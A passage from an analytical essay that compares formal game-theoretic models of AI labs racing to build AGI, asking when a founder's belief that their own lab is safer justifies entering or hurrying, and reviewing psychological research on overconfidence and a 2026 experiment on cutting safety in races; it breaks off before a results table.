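Tan's follower assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that if the founder waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nothing happens. The worried founder's threshold becomes (15 − 10q)/0.9 and the optimist's becomes (10.5 − 0.5q)/0.99. The two are equal when q is about 57%, and at lower values the optimist goes first again. So the reversal needs both of the beliefs in Altman's email, because distrust of the rival lowers the threshold much less unless the founder is also convinced that the rival will go ahead.

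*Against racing to AGI*, which is about states, takes no position on what to do when an opponent is certain to race, because it considers that certainty unrealistic. It argues that racing may convince an opponent that mutual restraint is impossible. In the same way, a founder whose preparations hurry a rival along would raise the q that seems to justify those preparations. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says the results differ because the RAND model describes a choice that both sides make before the race has started.

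The winner may also not take everything. Tan's full model gives the follower a share S of the prize, and Tan suggests creating one through a windfall clause, an agreement to share out the enormous profits that an AGI might bring. Tan does not combine this with the saviour premium, but the same subtraction as before shows that V must exceed:

[I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/[(1 − S)π_self − Sπ_rival]

If the follower gets 30% of the prize, the optimist prefers to lead only above 25.3 and the worried founder only above 12.8. If the players split the prize equally, the optimist never has a reason to hurry, and the worried founder has a reason only above 100. When D is 100, however, the worried founder's threshold is still zero in both cases. Sharing the prize makes winning less attractive, which is enough to hold back an optimist, but it does not make the rival look safer.

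Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races for military technology are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory. The assumption that the winner takes all is the extreme case of this.

Tan's game ends with the first deployment, so a founder who launches safely also stops the rival from launching. This may be the most doubtful assumption. If the rival deploys afterwards anyway, with the same 0.8 chance of safety, going first prevents nothing and adds the founder's own risk to the rival's. For a founder who would have stayed out after a rival's launch, the threshold then rises from 5.6 to 15.6, while the optimist's is 10.6. Being safer than a rival is therefore a reason to go first only if doing so keeps the rival's AI off the market or makes it harmless.

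*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that the first AGI would have such power. Rivals could sabotage the leader with cyberattacks, for example. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its system, and then no human would hold the advantage.

Tan points out that D still cancels with many players because it appears in everyone's payoff. The saviour premium, however, depends on which lab would deploy next. If the worried founder faces one rival at 0.8 and another at 0.9, each equally likely to be next, the average gap is only 5 points and the threshold is 8.3. A founder deciding whether to hurry would therefore need to judge the whole field, but in the emails where OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind, they judged only that one competitor.

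The saviour threshold also doesn't allow for a lab that gets ahead and then uses its lead for safety work, because the formula for the saviour premium treats both labs' safety as fixed at the moment of the decision. Tan does assume that safety improves with time, according to the formula π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. This means that each halving of the remaining risk takes the same amount of time.

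If reliable monitoring shows that the rival can't deploy for a long while, Tan expects the leader to return to the rule for a player with no rival. A worried founder with a secure lead would then wait for 16.7 again, and could be more careful than the optimist, having much more to gain from reducing the risk. If the prize is worth 20 and D is 50, halving the remaining risk is worth 3.5 to the worried founder, who puts it at 10%, and 0.35 to the optimist, who puts it at 1%.

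Tan doubts that the calm would last. Once the slower lab learns that the leader is almost ready, it may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything, and monitoring makes this easier by showing the slower lab how close the leader is.

Safety work can also bring a launch forward while the race is still close. If the worried founder raises their own lab's safety from 0.9 to 0.95 and the rival stays at 0.8, the safety gap widens and the threshold drops from 5.6 to 2.6. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect, which they call risk compensation. In their model, making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because states respond by deploying more dangerous versions than they otherwise would.

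### Enmity and distrust

Besides deploying early, a team can speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

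A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on how tempted the runner-up is to overtake. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which happens at:

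s = Δ/e

With an advantage of 0.2, the leader can take precautions of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, or 0.8 if enmity is 0.25. Lower enmity also increases precautions when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If five teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises everyone's precautions from 0.4 to 0.8. In both this model and Stafford and colleagues' model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

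Distrust of a rival's safety has the same effect as enmity. Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on how safe a given level of precaution is. If the runner-up instead believes the leader's precautions work only a fraction k as well as its own would, it values the leader's victory at ks rather than s, just as a runner-up with an enmity of 1 − k would. The worried founder's figures of 0.9 and 0.8, applied to equal precautions, make k equal to 8/9, so a founder with no hostility behaves as if their enmity were 0.11.

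A runner-up can both have real enmity toward the leader and distrust it. If its real enmity is 0.4, this much distrust raises its effective enmity to 0.47, which lowers the leader's precautions from 0.5 to 0.43. A leading lab could therefore spend more time on safety if it could convince its closest rival that it was safe.

Plain optimism reduces precautions more than distrust does in this model. Suppose the runner-up thinks that even a team with no precautions would cause a disaster only 10% of the time. It sees almost no downside to cutting its precautions, so it drops them all, and the leader must lower its own to 0.2 to stay ahead. Distrust could push the leader that low only if the runner-up thought the leader's precautions were worthless. So a belief in one's own superior safety can bring a launch forward more than optimism does in Tan's model, but it can reduce precautions less than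 optimism does in this one.

Musk's fear of DeepMind was enmity in the strict sense, because he feared that DeepMind would succeed. Altman's remark about Google could express either enmity or distrust. The difference matters because evidence that a rival's precautions work could ease distrust, but would make someone who feared the rival's success more anxious. Bova and colleagues show that sharing the winnings reduces enmity. If teams pledge half the prize to causes that they regard with an enmity of 0.4, effective enmity between them falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the leader's precautions rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If the runner-up also distrusts the leader as before, precautions rise only to 0.6.

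Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. Teams take the most precautions when none knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that discovers a close competitor has a reason to cut its precautions. This supports Tan's worry about monitoring near the end of a race.

### Whether this is the unilateralist's curse

The saviour threshold has less in common with the unilateralist's curse than Tan implies by writing that it formalises the curse. The curse comes from mistaken estimates and gets worse as more people are able to act. Tan's formula has only two players and doesn't include estimation errors, so the founder's threshold falls even if they have judged both labs perfectly.

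Holding back also has different consequences. In the cases Bostrom and colleagues describe, a harmful step doesn't happen if everyone who could take it declines. Tan's founder believes the rival is the group's least cautious member and is about to take the step regardless. Advice to defer to the group's more cautious members would therefore be much less persuasive to this founder.

One historical case that Bostrom and colleagues use is closer to Tan's idea than to their own. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use a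 bomb offensively. Both errors made the safety gap he perceived too large.

Errors like Rotblat's can produce something very like the curse. Suppose ten groups are each thinking of starting a lab, and each estimates how much safer it would be than the existing leader. None would actually be safer, and their estimates err independently, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average estimate is then about zero, but the highest of the ten averages about 15 points. With five groups, the highest would average about 12.

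The group with the highest estimate has the strongest reason to enter the race and to deploy early. In the worked example, a founder who gives their own lab a 0.9 chance of safety and believes there is a gap of 15 points would deploy at 2.8. Because the gap does not exist, the founder should deploy at 11.1 instead.

Founders who learned from the same people and read the same research would share some of their errors, so their estimates would be less spread out. If half the variance is shared, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 11 points instead of 15. A shared tendency to think well of oneself would instead raise every estimate.

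Selection also matters less if labs actually differ in safety. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the general problem that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment. In their correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that with three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart, in which case the chooser also picks the best option 92% of the time. So if the true differences between labs were around 20 points, the group that thought itself safest would usually be right. Tan suggests that such differences could arise simply because some labs invest more in safety.

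A founder who knows about this problem can correct for it. Smith and Winkler recommend combining a high estimate with what one believed before making it. Suppose a founder estimates a gap of 15 points, with the same 10-point error as before, and thinks that true gaps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate and the prior belief then deserve equal weight, so the founder should cut the estimate to 7.5 points. If true gaps have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the founder should cut it to 3.

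This correction is easier than the one for the unilateralist's curse, where all the actors estimate the same thing and the right correction depends on how many actors there are. Here, each founder estimates something different, which is how safe their own lab would be. If the errors are independent, a founder can make the whole correction without knowing how many other groups considered starting a lab.

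Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could carry out even their own version of the correction, since human judgement is limited and real stakes are rarely easy to quantify. A founder would also have to know how much labs differ, which is what is in dispute. Even a large correction can leave the order reversed. The founder who cuts the gap from 15 points to 3 now waits until the prize is worth 9.4, which is much longer than before, but the plain optimist waits until it is worth 10.1.

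## Formal models of when a safer lab lowers the total risk

Even if a founder is right that their lab would be safer than the existing leader, starting it could make a catastrophe more likely. The new lab lowers the risk if it takes a lead that a less safe lab would otherwise have had, but it also raises the risk because one more competitor makes everyone move faster.

Founders usually defend starting a lab by saying that if they don't build the technology, someone worse will. Altman made an early version of this argument in a 2015 email about Google. The argument includes the benefit of displacing a worse lab but omits the added risk from speeding up development. It also depends on the assumptions that somebody will build the technology and that whichever lab comes second will do no harm.

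### A break-even calculation

The figures in this example are invented and come from no published model. An existing lab has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads. A new lab would have a 15% chance, and if it enters, it has a one-in-three chance of taking the lead. Without the new lab, the total risk is 30%. With it, and before counting any acceleration, the total risk is:

⅓ × 15% + ⅔ × 30% = 25%

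Entry therefore lowers the total risk only if the acceleration it causes adds less than 5 percentage points of risk. This limit is the new lab's chance of leading multiplied by the true safety gap. If the true gap is 5 points instead of 15, the limit falls to 1.7 points. A founder who mistakes a 5-point gap for a 15-point one would accept up to three times as much added risk as they should.

The new lab might also make its rival safer by example, as in Amodei's race to the top. If p is the new lab's chance of leading, g the safety gap and m the number of points by which its example cuts the rival's risk, the limit becomes:

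p × g + (1 − p) × m

The table gives the highest acceleration cost, in percentage points, at which entry still breaks even.

| True safety gap | Rival's risk unchanged | Rival's risk cut by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| **15 points** | 5 | 7 |
| **5 points** | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| **None** | 0 | 2 |

If a lab will probably not lead, reducing its rival's risk lowers the total risk more than reducing its own by the same amount. With a one-in-three chance of leading, cutting the rival's risk by one percentage point helps as much as cutting its own by two. Even a lab that was no safer than its rival could do some good by making the rival safer.

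The answer depends most on the acceleration cost. Each extra point of it adds a full point to the total risk, because it applies whoever leads. Cutting the rival's risk by a point lowers the total by two-thirds of a point, and widening the safety gap by a point lowers it by only a third. The acceleration cost is also very hard to measure, since nobody can observe the race that would have happened without the new lab. A founder can raise the limit by racing harder, and an even chance of leading would lift it from 5 points to 7.5, but racing harder also raises the acceleration cost.

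Suppose now that the lab that comes second, so far treated as harmless, has a 30% chance of deploying its own AI anyway, with the same risk as before. The total risk with the new lab is then 29.7%, which leaves room for only a third of a percentage point of acceleration. If the chance of a second deployment is above 32%, the new lab's entry raises the total risk even without acceleration.

The limit also depends heavily on whether somebody would build the technology regardless. Suppose that AI developers had a 10% chance of agreeing to hold back, that holding back carries no risk, and that the new lab's entry removes this chance. The risk without the new lab is then 27%, and the limit falls from 5 percentage points to 2. If the chance of an agreement was one in six, the limit is zero.

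### What another lab does to the speed of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates the risk added by acceleration. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The danger rises with capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge grows.

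Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which three labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model then gives these results for other numbers of labs:

| Racing labs | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **Three** | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five** | 14.6 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, a third lab adds 22 points, a fourth adds 6, and a fifth adds nothing because the others are already going as fast as they can. These increases come entirely from faster racing, because all the labs are equally safe and Gan assumes that their combined danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many there are.

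The break-even calculation can use these results if only the leader can cause a catastrophe and each lab is equally likely to lead. A third lab would then lower the total risk only if its own risk was under about 9% while its rivals' risk was 75%. A fourth would need to be under about 56% while its rivals were at 81%, and a fifth would need only to be safer than the rest. The replacement argument is therefore much stronger for a lab that joins a crowded race than for one that helps to start it. By that reasoning, OpenAI needed a larger safety advantage over its rivals in 2015 than xAI or SSI did later, although Gan's model covers only the last stretch of development.

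Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and its 75% danger at full speed is the highest value Gan considers. When Gan lowers that danger to 25%, racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, compared with a rule that sets one pace for every lab. The finding that a fifth lab is harmless also depends on the assumption that combined danger stays fixed. If each new lab brings its own danger, the total keeps rising with the number of labs.

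The speed of development affects the total risk because safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that in a race, AI systems at each level of capability have less time to help with safety research before more capable ones replace them. In Gan's model, a month of safety work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%. But slower development also means that dangerous systems are in use for more months. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would increase the total risk in this model.

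Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that danger rises with the number of competitors. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can produce not only a race to the bottom but also too little entry, because firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

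In Gan's model, if all three labs raise safety research from 5% of their computing power to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, which is almost exactly the risk with two labs at 5%. This suggests that for a race to the top to offset the risk added by a third lab, that lab would have to persuade the others to join it in devoting five times as much of their computing power to safety. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster, which they do because with more safety research, each month of delay prevents less danger.

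A safer lab could also slow down and hope that others follow. If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, achieving 27% of the improvement that a rule binding every lab would bring. UChicago Harris (2026) similarly reports, in an article about the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. A government-backed project that put safety before speed could have the same effect. But a lab that slows down is less likely to lead, so it gives up some of the displacement that may have justified founding it.

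### Helping a more cautious competitor

Investors and cloud companies can act on the same belief by backing an existing lab they think is safer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled this support as a discount on computing power and asked which competitor should get it.

Each lab in their model buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. Performance decides who is likely to win, so a lab with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. Two equations describe what the spending achieves:

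p = B × X_pᵝ

s = A × X_sᵅ × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the computing power a lab spends on performance (p) and safety (s). Safety is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B are the productivity of each kind of spending, and α and β set how quickly its returns grow. When θ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a lab that doubles both kinds of spending lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and every lab loses an amount d if there is one.

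Labs can disagree about A, and a lab that thinks A is low believes safety is expensive. Jensen and colleagues call such a lab safety-conscious. In their model, safety is equally hard for every lab but some labs underestimate the difficulty, which resembles what safety-motivated founders often believe about their rivals. In the main example, one lab correctly believes that A is 10 while its rival believes it is higher. A subsidy halves the price of computing power for the lab that receives it.

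Jensen and colleagues found that if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the safety-conscious lab is the better choice for every combination of values they tested. If any lab can cause a disaster, even a very large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that subsidising the safety-conscious lab is better. If that lab is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, subsidising it often makes a disaster more likely.

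The harm arises because, when a cautious lab becomes more competitive, its less cautious rival moves computing power from safety to performance to keep up, and the cautious lab may be unable to offset the lost safety. Subsidizing the less cautious lab can work better, because it relieves the pressure on the lab most tempted to cut safety. The cautious lab then falls behind, but it won't give up as much safety to catch up. A rival that thinks safety is trivial presumably uses little computing power for it and so has little to cut, which would explain why the result changes when the difference is large.

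Jensen and colleagues also tried defining safety-consciousness as fear of disaster, meaning a higher d. Under many conditions, subsidising the lab that fears disaster less is then the better choice. In one example, where one lab thought a disaster would be twice as bad as its rival did, this held no matter how much harder it was to make more capable systems safe. Making safety spending ten times as productive and performance spending half as productive made the more fearful lab the better choice, but only where capable systems were much harder to make safe. A founder's alarm about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether supporting their lab will reduce the danger.

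A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely whichever lab gets it, because the other lab can no longer compete and the subsidised one can focus on safety. This supports the idea of a safe leader with a long lead, but it assumes that the lab wants only to win. A founder who also wants advanced AI soon, for instance to cure diseases, might use the advantage to move faster instead.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and checked each claim at a limited number of values, so the claims are not proven. In the model, no lab can enter or leave the race, so the results apply to helping an existing lab and not to founding one. Every lab also values performance for itself, and values safety only because it would lose the prize and d in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that a competitor who cared purely about safety would behave differently. Safety-motivated founders would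 say this partly describes them. Such a lab might refuse to cut corners, but its success would still put pressure on rivals who were willing to.

### Joint restraint

The replacement argument compares a dangerous lab with a less dangerous one and leaves out the possibility that neither builds the technology yet. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes the two possible responses to the fear that somebody will build a machine that takes over the world and kills everyone. People can build a machine that takes over earlier without killing anyone, or they can try to prevent such machines from being built, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are.

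A common reply is that restraint is unrealistic. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes him and disputes this reply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But if each side would rather stop as long as the other stops too, the problem is how to assure each that the other will stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined.

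In Gan's calibration, restraint could lower the risk far more than displacement could. A common rule that nearly stopped capability research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk from 75% to 6%. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by only a year, the risk would still be 47%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a full pause to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow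 at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for a firm as the actual danger of a race starting from the threshold. The examples in the table use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

| Effective hazard | Example | Result |
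|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Firms can't sustain pacing, so they race |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing can each sustain themselves |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 1 | Pacing can sustain itself and constant racing can't |

At low hazards, each firm would gain by racing even if the other held back. In the middle range, each firm's best choice is to do what the other does, so neither can secure restraint by slowing down alone. When the hazard is 0.9 and the rival always races, a leader earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profits if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.345 if it races straight away. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

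Pacing is easier when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater, or the firms are more patient. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The threat of a renewed race helps keep both firms pacing. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either stops. In the middle range, this works if both firms can see a breach immediately.

Secrecy makes a breach more tempting, because a firm that hides its internal models can race unseen and gain a lead that its rival can't undo. At intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if each firm discovers the other's progress soon enough. With the same example values and a hazard that stays constant above the threshold, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay in discovery about seven times as long. At high hazards, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

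### Why danger deters in some models and not in others

Greater danger makes firms more cautious in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but not in Tan's model. Much of the difference comes from how a rival responds to restraint. Tan's rival will deploy no matter what the other player does, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other slow down and do the same. In their model, a firm that comes second also keeps earning, and a pause reduces the danger because safety research catches up.

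In Gan's model, each lab chooses a single pace for the whole takeoff, so labs can't respond to each other over time. A voluntary agreement would therefore collapse, since any lab could gain by speeding up and nobody could punish it later. If there are enough competitors, firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, as in Tan's "suicide region".

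Frontier labs today resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms in some ways. Several sell competing models, so second place is worth something, and they can observe each other's releases. Tan's assumptions would fit better if one lab were about to gain an advantage that no rival could ever overcome.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also leaves out factors that could make restraint easier or harder. A disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But the model has only two identical firms, which agree on where the safety threshold is. Safety research also advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, which excludes by assumption Anthropic's argument that it needs frontier models to make progress on safety.

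### How a perceived safety gap would affect restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's firms are identical, so neither has a reason to think itself safer. Suppose we extend their example by letting the firms disagree about which is safer. The hazard above the threshold is 0.6 whichever firm leads, so both could sustain pacing. But if each founder believes the hazard would be only 0.4 with their own lab ahead, each expects to gain by racing, and pacing breaks down even though the actual hazard is still 0.6.

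Greater danger makes this breakdown less likely. A founder breaks away if they underestimate their own lab's danger by more than 17% when the true hazard is 0.6, or by more than 44% when it is 0.9. The saviour premium, by contrast, grows with the size of the catastrophe. A founder who fears catastrophe could therefore hold back or hurry, depending on whether they expect the rival to respond to restraint.

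Distrust of the rival's safety can also strengthen or weaken the case for an agreement. A founder who thinks the rival is careless has more to fear from a renewed race, and so more reason to keep an agreement. But that founder also has more to fear from secret cheating, and would need better monitoring before agreeing. They may also doubt that a careless rival would ever stop.

*Racing to Ruin* models this last doubt. Development carries a constant risk of disaster, and each firm can stop for good, but the danger ends only once both have stopped. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. At high levels, two firms willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

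The trust required can be small. For one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh use, their formulas imply that immediate stopping becomes possible once each firm sees about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop, and that firms reach the high-trust range above about 17%. These thresholds are low partly because the danger in the example is large compared with the gain from continuing. Better monitoring does not always help. It encourages a firm to stop first, since a willing rival will soon notice and follow, but it also tempts each firm to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

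A founder who believes a rival would never stop has a reason to build first and a reason to reject restraint. If two founders believe this about each other, they may race and cause a disaster even though both would have been willing to stop.

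## Experiments on judging oneself safer and on cutting safety in a race

The formal models take a founder's trust in their own lab as given. For decades, psychologists have studied whether people overrate themselves compared with others, mostly by questioning drivers and students. Far fewer have studied what makes people cut safety in a race, but an experiment published in July 2026 tested this directly.

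### Drivers and moral qualities

Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked 161 people in the United States and Sweden to rank either their safety or their skill as drivers against the other participants. 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes thought they were safer than the median driver, though only half of a group can be above its median. Half of the Americans put themselves among the safest fifth. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study with 1,203 American drivers. On the two scales that asked for a ranking, over 90% thought they were safer than the median driver in their state.

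However, most members of a group can be safer than the group's mean. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* points out that most drivers have no accident in a typical period of one to three years, so in some data sets 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean. This can't explain Svenson's result, which concerned rank, but it could apply to labs. If four labs each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth had a 40% chance, the mean would be 12%, and four of the five founders could correctly say that their lab was safer than average. But if two founders each claimed to be safer than the other, they could not both be right.

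The better-than-average effect is the tendency to rate one's own qualities above those of the average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples from 124 articles, covering more than 950,000 people. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their peers. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, about 78% of people would rate themselves better than average. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, and larger among European Americans than among East Asians.

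A bias that every founder shares would make the selection effect worse. In the earlier example, at least one of five groups wrongly enters the race 58% of the time. If every group also overrated itself by 0.78 standard deviations, that would rise to 93%. The 0.78 is only a rough guide here, because psychologists measure it relative to differences between people, some of which are real.

People do have some idea of how good they are. Zell and colleagues cite an earlier review that found a correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and objective measures. Even if everyone overrates themselves, their ratings can still put them in the right order, as long as each person adds about the same amount to an accurate estimate. If founders overrated their labs' safety in this way, the one who claimed the largest safety advantage would still be the most likely to have it.

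Founders have often distrusted their rivals' character more than their engineering. Amodei, for example, cited dishonesty as a reason for leaving OpenAI. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) found that self-flattery is particularly strong for moral traits. They asked people online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, ten of them moral. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own trustworthiness at 6.1 on average and the average person's at 4.3.

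Part of that difference is reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so they give strangers cautious ratings near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated the reasonable part from how similar the participants' self-ratings were. Of the 270 people in the final analysis, 90% rated their own moral traits higher than this estimate could justify. The figure was 81% for traits such as competence and 50% for sociability.

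The method shows that people give themselves the benefit of the doubt and deny it to others, but it can't be used to determine who is honest. Tappin and McKay note that denying it to others might be prudent, since trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than distrusting an honest one. A founder could distrust a rival for the same reason, but in Tan's model that distrust makes the founder deploy sooner. Tappin and McKay did not test whether feeling morally superior changes how people behave.

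### Optimism about future events

Thinking oneself a careful driver is different from expecting to avoid an accident, which is optimism about a future event. Psychologists call such optimism absolute when people think their prospects are better than the facts justify, and comparative when they wrongly think their prospects are better than other people's. A founder who is mistakenly optimistic about their own lab shows the absolute kind, and one who wrongly believes the lab is safer than its rivals shows the comparative kind.

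In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how likely they were, compared with their classmates, to experience 42 events, such as owning a home or getting lung cancer. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, objected that unbiased people could produce this pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in the UK. If everyone knew their own future and answered on the usual scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 6% who will get the disease would circle +3, and the other 94% might circle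 −1. The average answer would be −0.76, which looks like optimism even though everyone is right. To bring the average to zero, the 6% would have to answer almost +16.

Small samples add to the distortion because they more often include too few people who will suffer a rare event than too many. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Someone with evidence of being at low risk can therefore overestimate their own danger and still rate it well below average. Experimenters have observed this combination of absolute pessimism and comparative optimism, which resembles the position of a founder who worries about AI but trusts their own lab.

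Rare good events help separate real optimism from these distortions. An optimist should expect more than their share of such events, whereas the distortions make unbiased people look pessimistic about them. Harris and colleagues asked 102 students in Cardiff to rate their chances of experiencing 40 events, compared with other people's, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.32 for bad events, which looks optimistic, but −0.46 for good ones, which looks pessimistic. An event's perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and its desirability explained none. Four further studies also found no remaining optimism. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* describes a similar pattern but attributes it partly to people thinking too much about their own chances and too little about everyone else's.

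Defenders of the original research reply that the objection applies mainly to comparisons averaged over a group. It is much weaker when researchers check people's predictions against what later happens to them. They can also point out that people are more optimistic about things they think they control. In a survey of more than 8,600 people about COVID-19, *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* found an optimism effect of 0.80 standard deviations for catching the virus, which people thought they could influence, and 0.35 for how ill it would make them. Harris and colleagues answer that unbiased people would show this difference too. A non-smoker has a lower risk of lung cancer than an average that includes smokers, and a lab that takes more precautions could likewise be right to think itself safer.

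The objection does little to weaken Svenson's result, because at most half of a group can rank above its midpoint, however rare accidents are. The evidence that people overrate their own care and honesty is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underrate their own chance of a rare disaster. A founder who believes their lab is safer usually relies on both kinds of judgement, that the lab is more careful and that its care will make a catastrophe less likely.

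Optimistic statements may not reflect what people believe. Simmons and Massey (2012) note that people may give optimistic forecasts of things they control, such as when a project will finish, to motivate themselves. A founder who says their lab will be safer may partly be setting a goal for it.

### The July 2026 race experiment

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

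The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe was risky only for a player who won or tied. That player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 60% group, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

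The table shows a player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round. The last column shows the percentage of participants' actual choices that were Unsafe from the second round onwards.

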